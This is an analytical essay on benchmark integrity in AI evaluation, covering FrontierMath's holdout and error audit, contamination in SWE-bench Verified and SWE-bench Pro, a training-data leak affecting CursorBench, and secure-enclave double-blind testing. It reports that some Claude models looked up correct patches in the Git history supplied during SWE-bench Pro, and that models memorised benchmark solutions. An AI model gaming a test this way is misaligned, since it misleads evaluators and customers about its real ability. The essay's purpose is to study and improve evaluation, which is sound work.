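The economist Paul Romer thought the planned holdout was worthless. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he points out that Epoch's problems must have solutions, so OpenAI could pay other mathematicians, or even the original authors, to provide them. Rival companies could not do this because they never received the questions. Romer compares OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam paper early and hires help to prepare the answers.

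OpenAI could afford to hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. If each problem took an expert three working days, ten mathematicians could finish in three weeks. OpenAI could also run its own models on each problem many times. The answers are hard to guess, so if several separate attempts reach the same long number, it is probably right unless they share a mistake. Even without the answers, a developer could study the questions to see which branches of mathematics to train its models on.

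A holdout of this kind guards against accidents, but not against a company that is determined to cheat. If a file of solutions accidentally ended up in OpenAI's training data, the held-out solutions would not be in it. A researcher there also couldn't casually score a new model on the held-out problems, because they would first have to work out the answers. M-GATE, the private language test, has similar protection because its makers send developers the questions without the answers.

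Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately and had no reason to lie, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. Romer replies that lying can be profitable in a market where one company may win everything, even if the truth comes out later. This is a good argument against relying on reputation, but Romer offers no evidence that OpenAI lied. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment, but Epoch later tested OpenAI's models and published separate scores for the problems that OpenAI could and could not see.

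### Comparing the two sets of problems

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems OpenAI had access to than on those held out, whereas memorised answers should have made them do better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were held out. The next model did much better on the held-out problems than on the others, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting".

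| Model and problems | Solved, open to OpenAI | Solved, held out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.2 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as unusual as the one observed if only chance were at work. (Epoch gave the last row as percentages, so its counts are approximate.) Take GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4. It solved 18 of the 48 problems. If it made no difference whether a problem was held out, those 18 would be a random draw from the 48, and on average 7.5 of them would come from the 20 held-out problems. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the chance of drawing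 exactly 11 is

C(20, 11) × C(28, 7) / C(48, 18) = 167,960 × 1,184,040 / 7,309,837,001,104 ≈ 0.027

The chance of drawing 11 or more is 0.035. Drawing four or fewer, at the other extreme, is at least as unlikely and adds 0.033. The total of 0.068 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, which is consistent with Epoch's statement that the difference is not statistically significant.

GPT-5.2 Pro's result does pass the threshold, but in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce. The three Tier 4 results aren't independent evidence, because successive models tend to solve the same problems. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that at least one earlier model had solved.

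The most likely explanation is that the held-out Tier 4 problems were easier, or that fewer of them contained mistakes. Either would make the comparison less reassuring. If a model that had memorised no answers would score 10% on the open problems and 50% on the held-out ones, a model that scored 18% and 50% might have memorised a few. Epoch is right that the results show no sign of overfitting, but they cannot rule it out.

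Models from other companies could help settle this, because Anthropic and Google received neither set. If their models also scored 30 or 40 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap would come from the problems themselves. Any remaining advantage for OpenAI's models on the open problems would then be a better estimate of a leak's effect.

Even if the two sets are equally difficult, 20 held-out problems are too few to detect anything but a very large leak. If a model solves six of the 20 (30%), it would have to solve at least 17 of the 28 open problems (61%) for the p-value to fall below 0.05. A model that can solve 30% of the problems unaided would typically reach that score only if it had memorised about 12 of the 28 answers, and even then it would fall short by chance about half the time. A leak of four or five answers would usually go unnoticed.

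On Tiers 1–3, which have more problems, GPT-5.4 Pro did score higher on the ones open to OpenAI, by ten points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the result doesn't support the suspicion. It doesn't rule it out either, because the margin of error is about 15 points either way and the true gap could be anything from slightly below zero to about 25 points. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a 25-point gap would mean that the model had memorised about two-fifths of the open problems.

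The comparison on Tiers 1–3 also has the weakness Romer described. If OpenAI had worked out the held-out answers and trained on them, scores on both groups of questions would rise and the gap would disappear. Tier 4's holdout is better because OpenAI did not receive the questions in advance, but testing OpenAI's models has since made it semi-private. Epoch even ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website when it had technical trouble with the API.

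A model can also find a shortcut without any leak. Epoch AI allows web searches because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5.4 Pro correctly answered a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had, apparently using a 2011 paper unknown to the problem's author. Epoch notes that the paper let the model skip much of the intended work.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

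The secrecy also hid the quality of the problems. By the time Epoch launched FrontierMath, expert reviewers had checked every problem, and a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate to the error rates of other major tests, such as ImageNet.

The true rate was about eight times as high. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the test, and Epoch released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these figures:

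| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch had corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Bad luck in the original sample cannot explain the difference. If 42% of problems were faulty and the second reviewers had checked only 20, they would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding no more than one error. Either they missed most of the errors or the problems that Epoch added later were much worse. Missing them would be understandable, since reading a solution and finding it plausible is a much weaker check than solving the problem from scratch. By 2026, AI models could attempt every problem independently, and reviewers had a reason to look again when a model kept reaching a different answer.

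Epoch had already corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, which raised several models' scores. One had a fault in its grading software and the other had a fault in the question. Epoch also found that one of its published problems didn't ask what its author had meant to ask. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the answer key was for the intended question.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

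The old scores had made the remaining room for progress look much larger than it was. On Tiers 1–3, a mathematician who solved every sound problem but was marked wrong on every faulty one would have scored about 57%. The real limit would have been somewhat higher, because some faulty problems were probably still solvable. That spring, OpenAI had reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 43.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The best model may therefore have been close to the highest possible score, but a reader would have concluded that it could solve only about half the problems. Epoch had made a similar misjudgement in October 2025, when a headline listed in its *AI in math* put less than 70% of FrontierMath within reach of the models of the time. Some of the remaining problems must have been out of reach only because the question or the answer was wrong.

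The audit also provides some evidence about memorisation. A model that had memorised the answer key would have received credit for repeating the key's mistakes. When Epoch corrected those mistakes, the model would have lost that credit and other companies' models would have gained on it. The ranking hardly changed, so OpenAI's models probably had not memorised wrong answers on a large scale.

A more direct check is to search Epoch's old records for models that gave the same wrong number as the answer key. The answers are nearly impossible to guess, so a match is unlikely to be a lucky guess, though the model might have made the author's mistake independently. If OpenAI's models matched wrong answers more often than other companies' models did, and only on problems open to OpenAI, that would be strong evidence of a leak. A few such matches would be more informative than the comparison of 28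 problems with 20.

### Did secrecy delay the corrections?

Humanity's Last Exam went through a similar process in public. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released this test of expert knowledge in early 2025, and published most of its questions and answers. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers then had specialists review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%. Because most of the questions were public, anyone with the expertise could read them and form a view.

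Outsiders exposed the exam's problems about six months after its release, whereas FrontierMath took 19 months to reach its corrected version. Secrecy probably explains part of the difference. No outside group could have checked FrontierMath as FutureHouse checked the exam without OpenAI's written permission to see the answers. Apart from Epoch and its contributors, only OpenAI could have noticed a pattern of mistakes.

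But publication does not guarantee a quick correction. The faulty sample problem had been public since about February 2025, and Epoch did not fix it until January 2026. FrontierMath is also harder to check than most tests. Checking one of its answers may take several days of original work, whereas a chemist can look up a disputed fact in an afternoon. The AI models that made a full review practical did not exist in 2024.

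Epoch could have kept the problems secret and still learned about the errors sooner. It could have paid a few independent mathematicians, bound by contract, to solve a random sample without seeing the answers. If the sample had 40 problems and the true error rate was 42%, they would probably have disagreed with the answer key on about 17 of them. NIST's face recognition tests and M-GATE would benefit from the same kind of check.

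### Saturation

The corrected Tier 4 was a useful test for less than three months. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI models had by then solved every problem at least once and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

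OpenAI's access was probably not the main reason for its score. Three months earlier, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the same problems, and Anthropic had no right to see any of them. Better mathematical ability can therefore explain most of OpenAI's score. Access could still account for a few points, which matters when deciding which company is ahead.

Funding from a developer doesn't necessarily lead to a flattering result either. xAI, the maker of Grok, paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Unlike in the OpenAI deal, readers could see who had paid, and xAI did not own the questions.

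### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's newer tests use problems that no mathematician has solved, so there is no answer key to steal, sell or get wrong. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced 14 such problems in January 2026, with a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Epoch is the sole owner of this test and publishes the questions.

To mark answers that nobody knows yet, Epoch chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and wrote a program for each, called a verifier. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular pattern of symmetry, the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians believed that such a polynomial existed but had never found one, though a computer can quickly test any candidate. Other problems ask for a method that works for every whole number. A verifier cannot try them all, so it tests the method on numbers too large for a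 brute-force search. Epoch tests each verifier on easier versions of the problem that already have solutions.

OpenAI is also the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers, according to Epoch AI. Anyone may buy it on the same terms, and buyers must report any success to Epoch. This access is much less of a concern than access to answers, because a candidate that passes a sound verifier is a real solution, however many candidates the developer submits. The risk is an unsound verifier, since unlimited use gives a buyer more chances to find a candidate that passes without solving the problem. Epoch acknowledges this possibility, and has removed two problems because their verifiers did not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

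Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the problems have no solution, and Epoch AI hopes the share is below 40%. A model may therefore fail a problem only because the problem has no solution. The set also favours problems that ask for a concrete object, which leaves out much of mathematics.

The test also doesn't produce a score for ranking models, because once somebody solves a problem, the solution is public and Epoch retires it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports the first success, on a conjecture that Will Brian had proposed and had been unable to prove since 2019. Epoch later decided that the problem had not been notable enough to include. By August 2026, people working with AI had produced the M23 polynomial and a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of ones and minus ones that mathematicians had long sought. These results raised the question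 of who deserved the credit, and one of the M23 team said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch added the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was essential but did not work alone.

A second test, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), does give scores. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked its 68 problems from the 652 unsolved ones on a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's questions. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour time limit and no internet access. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI's well-known successes on open problems don't amount to a systematic study, which would need to give every model the same problems and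 budget.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra's result is remarkable, but it is little evidence for ranking the models, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.5 for two successes against none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, which Epoch does not count towards the score. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

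Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide a model's ability. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find the right idea but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

Contamination will return as people publish solutions. Epoch plans to drop every problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest. This works for published solutions, but a developer could still solve a problem privately, train its next model on the proof and present the result as a few hours' work. That would exaggerate what the model can do for $300, though the developer would first have to solve an open problem.

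## Coding tests written or run by the developers they rank

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but a separate organisation ran the project and published its own scores. For coding tests, developers have often done more of the work themselves. OpenAI curated the standard coding test of 2024 and 2025, and the company that makes the code editor Cursor ranks its own models on tasks from its own engineers. Language-processing researchers had argued about this kind of conflict of interest years earlier, and one group measured it.

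### Organisers who enter their own contests

In a shared task, research teams build systems for the same problem and an organiser scores them, as in the TREC tracks. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, reviewed about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016. To compare results from contests of different sizes, they gave each team a normalised rank:

(rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

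The winner gets 0 and the last team gets 1. Coming second among 13 teams gives 1/12, or about 0.08.

Organisers who entered their own contests had an average rank of 0.08, compared with 0.23 for teams made up entirely of company staff and 0.52 for teams with no company members.

Nissim and colleagues write that organisers took part in 5.8% of the tasks, but this is probably the share of teams. They count 56 organiser teams and 910 others, so organisers made up 5.8% of the 966 teams. Six contests with a handful of entrants each could not have included 56 organiser teams.

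They suggest that organisers did well because the contests they entered were small, with only 3.5 teams on average, but size alone can't explain it. If results were pure luck, the average normalised rank would be 0.5 in a contest of any size, because the formula adjusts for the number of teams. The organisers averaged 0.08, which is about what a team would get by winning three out of four four-team contests and coming second in the other.

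Expertise is a better innocent explanation. In *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) point out that for some languages the organisers are among the few people able to enter. People who care enough about a problem to run a contest on it are probably good at it. The company teams' results show that a team can do far better than average without inside access.

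Organisers may also rank higher because seeing the data first gives them an unfair advantage. They can train their systems for longer, look at the test questions, or pick questions that suit their own system. They may also benefit unintentionally, because whoever wrote the labelling rules knows how the labellers settled borderline cases. The averages can't separate skill from access, but comparing each organiser's rank with the same team's rank in similar contests run by other people would help.

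Researchers disagree about whether organisers should compete in their own contests. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 167 researchers, in which 60% leaned towards letting organisers compete. Some opponents would publish the organiser's score as a baseline but leave it out of the ranking. Some supporters feared that a ban would discourage people from organising contests.

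Nissim and colleagues would allow organisers to compete if they disclose that they are doing so, but found that organisers did not always disclose it. With disclosure, readers know about the conflict of interest but not how many places in the ranking the organiser gained from it. Including the organiser's method as an unranked baseline seems better, since other researchers still learn how well it works and the organiser loses only the chance to win.

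### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns real software repairs into test tasks. Each task starts with a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a patch, a set of code changes. Tests hidden from the model then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else.

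Some of these tests rejected correct patches, and some reports were too vague. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the project to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The test therefore informed OpenAI's safety decisions as well as its product announcements. Other developers adopted it, and it became the usual measure of progress in AI coding.

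OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

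The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

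The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so the leading models had very little left to gain. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 tended to fail. Tests that are too lenient let wrong solutions pass, so the audit would have missed most tasks with that fault.

Some models could pass the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the 500-task test. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. Faulty tasks therefore increase the advantage from contamination, because a model trained on the real fix has also been exposed to the unstated requirements.

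### One competitor audits the others

OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave another of its models, GPT-5, the description, the correct patch and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get the model being tested to reveal details it should not have known. A judge model rated the replies, and in the most serious cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced parts of the patches or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks.

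OpenAI published one example for each model, and the examples are not equally convincing. Gemini received only a task's identification number but produced the corrected rule for valid usernames. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about missing usernames, and its patch included a check for missing passwords, which the hint had not mentioned.

The example from Claude is weaker. Claude recited a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the correct patch deleted those lines. Any model taking the test can read them in the old code, and GPT-5's question already included the purpose of the change. The reply shows that Claude had learned Astropy's source code, but not that it had memorised the solution.

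OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so readers can't tell whether contamination helped one company more than another. It also reported no comparison with tasks written after the models' training, which would have shown how much a capable model can guess. GPT-5 may have been better at questioning some models than others.

OpenAI curated the test, competed on it, chose which rivals to examine and decided when the test was no longer useful. A company in that position could retire a test when its rivals start to win. But OpenAI also exposed its own model, and because the tasks are public, Anthropic and Google could question OpenAI's models in the same way.

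There is good reason to believe that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated, and evidence from other organisations supports this. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes a footnote from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic reports that its own checks flagged possible memorisation on SWE-bench Verified and two related tests. Epoch AI, an evaluator that does not compete, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. There is much less evidence about who gained from the contamination.

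### Copyleft licences and private code

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a test from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three sets. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The correct patches average 107 lines across about four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

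| Set | Tasks | Source | Access | GPT-5 at launch | Claude Opus 4.1 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone | 23.1% | 22.7% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale only | Not published | Not published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from startups | Scale, which publishes the scores | 14.9% | 17.8% |

The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These let anyone use and change the code, but anything they build from it and distribute must carry the same licence. A company that wants to keep its model private might leave such code out of its training data, in case a court decides that the licence extends to the model. Scale Labs calls this a "legal deterrent" on its official *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard.

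Developers can still collect the code despite the licence, so its effect depends on how they judge the legal risk. It would have little force if courts decided that training on code is fair use. On the forum Hacker News, someone who identified themselves as one of the test's makers called the licence "a best attempt at decontamination". Another commenter, who claimed to have worked on the question at Google, said the company tried not to train on code with restrictive licences. Neither comment shows what other developers do.

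OpenAI also ran its memorisation check on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified. No model recited a complete patch. The copyleft licences may have helped, but its patches, at about 107 lines, are also much harder to recite than patches of one or two lines. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could have compared patches of similar length from projects with and without copyleft licences.

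The held-out set is only partly secret, because its code also comes from public projects. Scale keeps the choice of tasks and the rewritten descriptions private, but the original fixes are online. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can show whether its developer tuned it to the 731 public tasks, but not whether it memorised open-source code in general, since that would raise both scores.

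Only the commercial set uses code that was never public. Scale bought it from startups and can't release it for legal reasons. Testing commercial models still exposes the code to their developers, so the set is only semi-private.

When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 scored 8.2 points lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 4.9 points lower. With only 276 commercial tasks, chance could explain Claude's gap but is unlikely to explain GPT-5's. Neither gap measures contamination, because the startups' code may be harder to work with. The held-out tasks would allow a fairer comparison, since Deng and colleagues chose them to resemble the public ones. But Scale said at launch that it would keep those scores off its public leaderboards, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

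Scale also ranks models made by Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads the public leaderboard with 61.5%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 59.1%, but the margins of error are more than three points either way, so the two are practically tied. First place is also less impressive because, according to the software company Morph, the leaderboard had no entry in September 2026 for newer rivals such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

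There is no evidence that Meta has seen the hidden tasks, and its stake in Scale is a weaker conflict of interest than OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath questions. But Scale holds both hidden sets, and readers have to trust it to keep them from Meta, its largest investor. Scale could make that easier by disclosing Meta's stake beside the scores and publishing its rules on who can open the files.

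### The faults in SWE-bench Pro

In May 2026, less than a year after SWE-bench Pro's release, VentureBeat reported that the files given to models during the test included each project's full Git history, a record of every change to its code. The correct patch was in that history, so a model could look it up instead of solving the task. An audit by Datacurve, which has a competing test called DeepSWE, had found Claude models doing this.

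Keeping the patches out of training data would not have prevented this, because the answer was available during the test. Datacurve had a commercial interest in exposing the fault, but anyone could check the claim by opening the public test files.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions. It replaced the test with DeepSWE, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis has since dropped DeepSWE too, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists three other tests.

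On 8 July, OpenAI retracted its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). In one example from The Decoder, the task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

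The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the audit makes the 80.3% look suspicious. Of the 200 tasks in the lower count, about 30 had tests that were too lenient, and the other 170 had tests or descriptions that could make a sound solution fail. A model that solved everything except those 170 would score 76.7%, so the leading model must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have copied or memorized the patches or guessed the unstated requirements, or some of the tasks may be fairer than the reviewers judged.

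OpenAI again had an interest in the outcome. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction coincided with OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for a different reason, and human engineers found more faults in it than OpenAI's agents did.

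According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its findings from both audits without the verdict on each task. With those verdicts, others could have checked the reviewers' work and recalculated every model's score on the sound tasks alone, to see whether the faults had hurt OpenAI's models more than its rivals'.

### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

A company can avoid public code by building a test from its own code. *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, by Jain, describes CursorBench, which uses requests that Cursor's engineers made to AI coding agents. Cursor traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task comes with a solution that its engineers accepted. Many tasks come from the company's internal code, which Jain argues makes models less likely to have seen them in training.

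That is a good argument when the models come from companies with no access to Cursor's code, but it doesn't work for a model that Cursor trains itself.

Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, on trillions of tokens of data that included records of how people and agents use Cursor. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) dates the model's appearance in Cursor's documentation to 8 July 2026, the day of OpenAI's retraction. Cursor disclosed in a note at the end of *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had "accidentally" gone into the training data. It said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though the size of the advantage was unclear. It left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement and said it had removed the data for future models.

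Cursor nevertheless lists Grok 4.5 on its CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk and a similar note. At its highest listed setting, the model scores 66.7% and ranks seventh. Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 70.5%. If the leak added four points at every setting, Grok 4.5 would rank fourteenth without it.

The uncertain score matters more because the leaderboard also compares cost. Grok 4.5 costs $1.51 per task, while Claude Opus 5 costs $3.91 for the same score and Fable 5 costs $17.32 at the setting that ranks first. A customer could reasonably conclude that Cursor's own model is the best value, but can't tell from the asterisk how far to discount the score.

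Cursor knows when its engineers finished each task, so it could estimate the effect by comparing Grok 4.5's lead or deficit against other models on tasks finished before and after the codebase snapshot was taken. The snapshot contains the solutions to the earlier tasks. For the later ones, it contains only the surrounding code, which is still useful but doesn't give away the answer. An unusually strong result on the earlier tasks would suggest that Grok 4.5 had memorised solutions. Cursor could also compare results on tasks from outside its codebase, where the snapshot should not help at all.

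Because Cursor's test and training data are both private, outsiders had no practical way to discover the mistake, and the company deserves credit for reporting it. Readers also have to trust the company that the test data was included by accident and that later models are free of it. By contrast, when test questions leaked into the training data of the German model Soofi S, outsiders found them because that data was public.

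The conflict has grown since SpaceX bought Cursor, which put the coding tool in the same corporate group as Grok, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). IDC also reports that Cursor lost some of its direct access to OpenAI's models when OpenAI withdrew from it, and a ranking is less informative if important rivals are missing. Cursor reports that the later Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1, a new version of the test. This version may well be free of the leak, but only Cursor can confirm that.

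Other developers also announce results on tests that nobody else can run. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI did not publish rivals' scores or explain how it built or checked the test. Such a result may help OpenAI's researchers follow their progress, but customers cannot use it to compare products.

### Proposed rules and their limits

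Governments have started to publish advice on benchmarks. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on AI 800-2, a draft meant to make test results more valid, transparent and reproducible. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes.

In a guide that builds on that draft, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting a test into three parts with no tasks in common. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, use 70% to 80% of the rest to adjust their prompts and settings, and calculate the final score on the remaining 20% to 30%, which they must not look at beforehand. This guards against adaptive overfitting by the evaluator but makes the result less precise. On a 500-task test, the final score might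 be based on 100 tasks, and chance would typically move a score of 80% by four points either way.

The guide also advises evaluators to keep full records of each run and search them for cheating. It mentions models that find solution files in the test environment, much as models did in SWE-bench Pro.

The guide's scope is a bigger problem for coding tests. It is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them and that NIST's draft covers agent tests in more depth. The guide is therefore not meant for developers that rank their own models on agent tests they wrote.

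Ganhotra proposes a rule that does cover such developers: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, every score should come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organiser did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the organiser should also publish a score for those alone. Ganhotra would hold companies' internal tests to the same standard.

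The second score would be the most useful part. It would give Grok 4.5 a number in place of an asterisk and show how the models rank on SWE-bench Pro without the broken tasks.

But readers still have to trust the company that writes the audit trail. Even if OpenAI described its review of Expert-SWE in detail, they couldn't tell whether the tasks were fair. Publishing the flaws in each private task could also reveal the task. Having an outsider check a sample confidentially would avoid both problems, and would also have helped FrontierMath. Until a developer allows this, its score on its own test would be better left unranked, as proposed for organisers' baselines in shared tasks.

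It would be safer still for a neutral organisation to hold the test and run every model. NIST's new programme works this way, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that interpret images as well as text, so it cannot yet replace the coding tests.

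## Testing a model when neither side sees the other's data

An organisation that runs tests for everyone still has to bring the model and the questions together on one computer. That usually means either showing the developer the questions or obtaining the model's weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

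*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had found a way to avoid this choice. Outsiders had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model on secret prompts, and neither side saw the other's data. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test, using unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran the second with its own prompts. Both tests were coordinated by PySyft, software written by OpenMined, a nonprofit.

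### Encryption inside the chip

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages sent over the internet, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Whoever runs the computer can then read the data in its memory. A company that rents out computers could also run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results. Secure enclaves guard against both risks.

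The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in main memory. It creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. AI models run mostly on a separate graphics processor, which needs the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's system also encrypts the connection between the two processors.

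The chip proves which program it is running with a signature that nobody else can produce. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The proof depends on the secrets staying in the chip and on the manufacturer protecting its own keys.

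### Checking the software

The chip's signed report is called an attestation. It identifies each piece of software by its hash, a short number calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash.

An enclave runs several layers of software, from the firmware that starts the machine to the operating system and the testing program. Each layer calculates the hash of the next before starting it. If somebody had tampered with the operating system, its hash in the report would not match the expected one.

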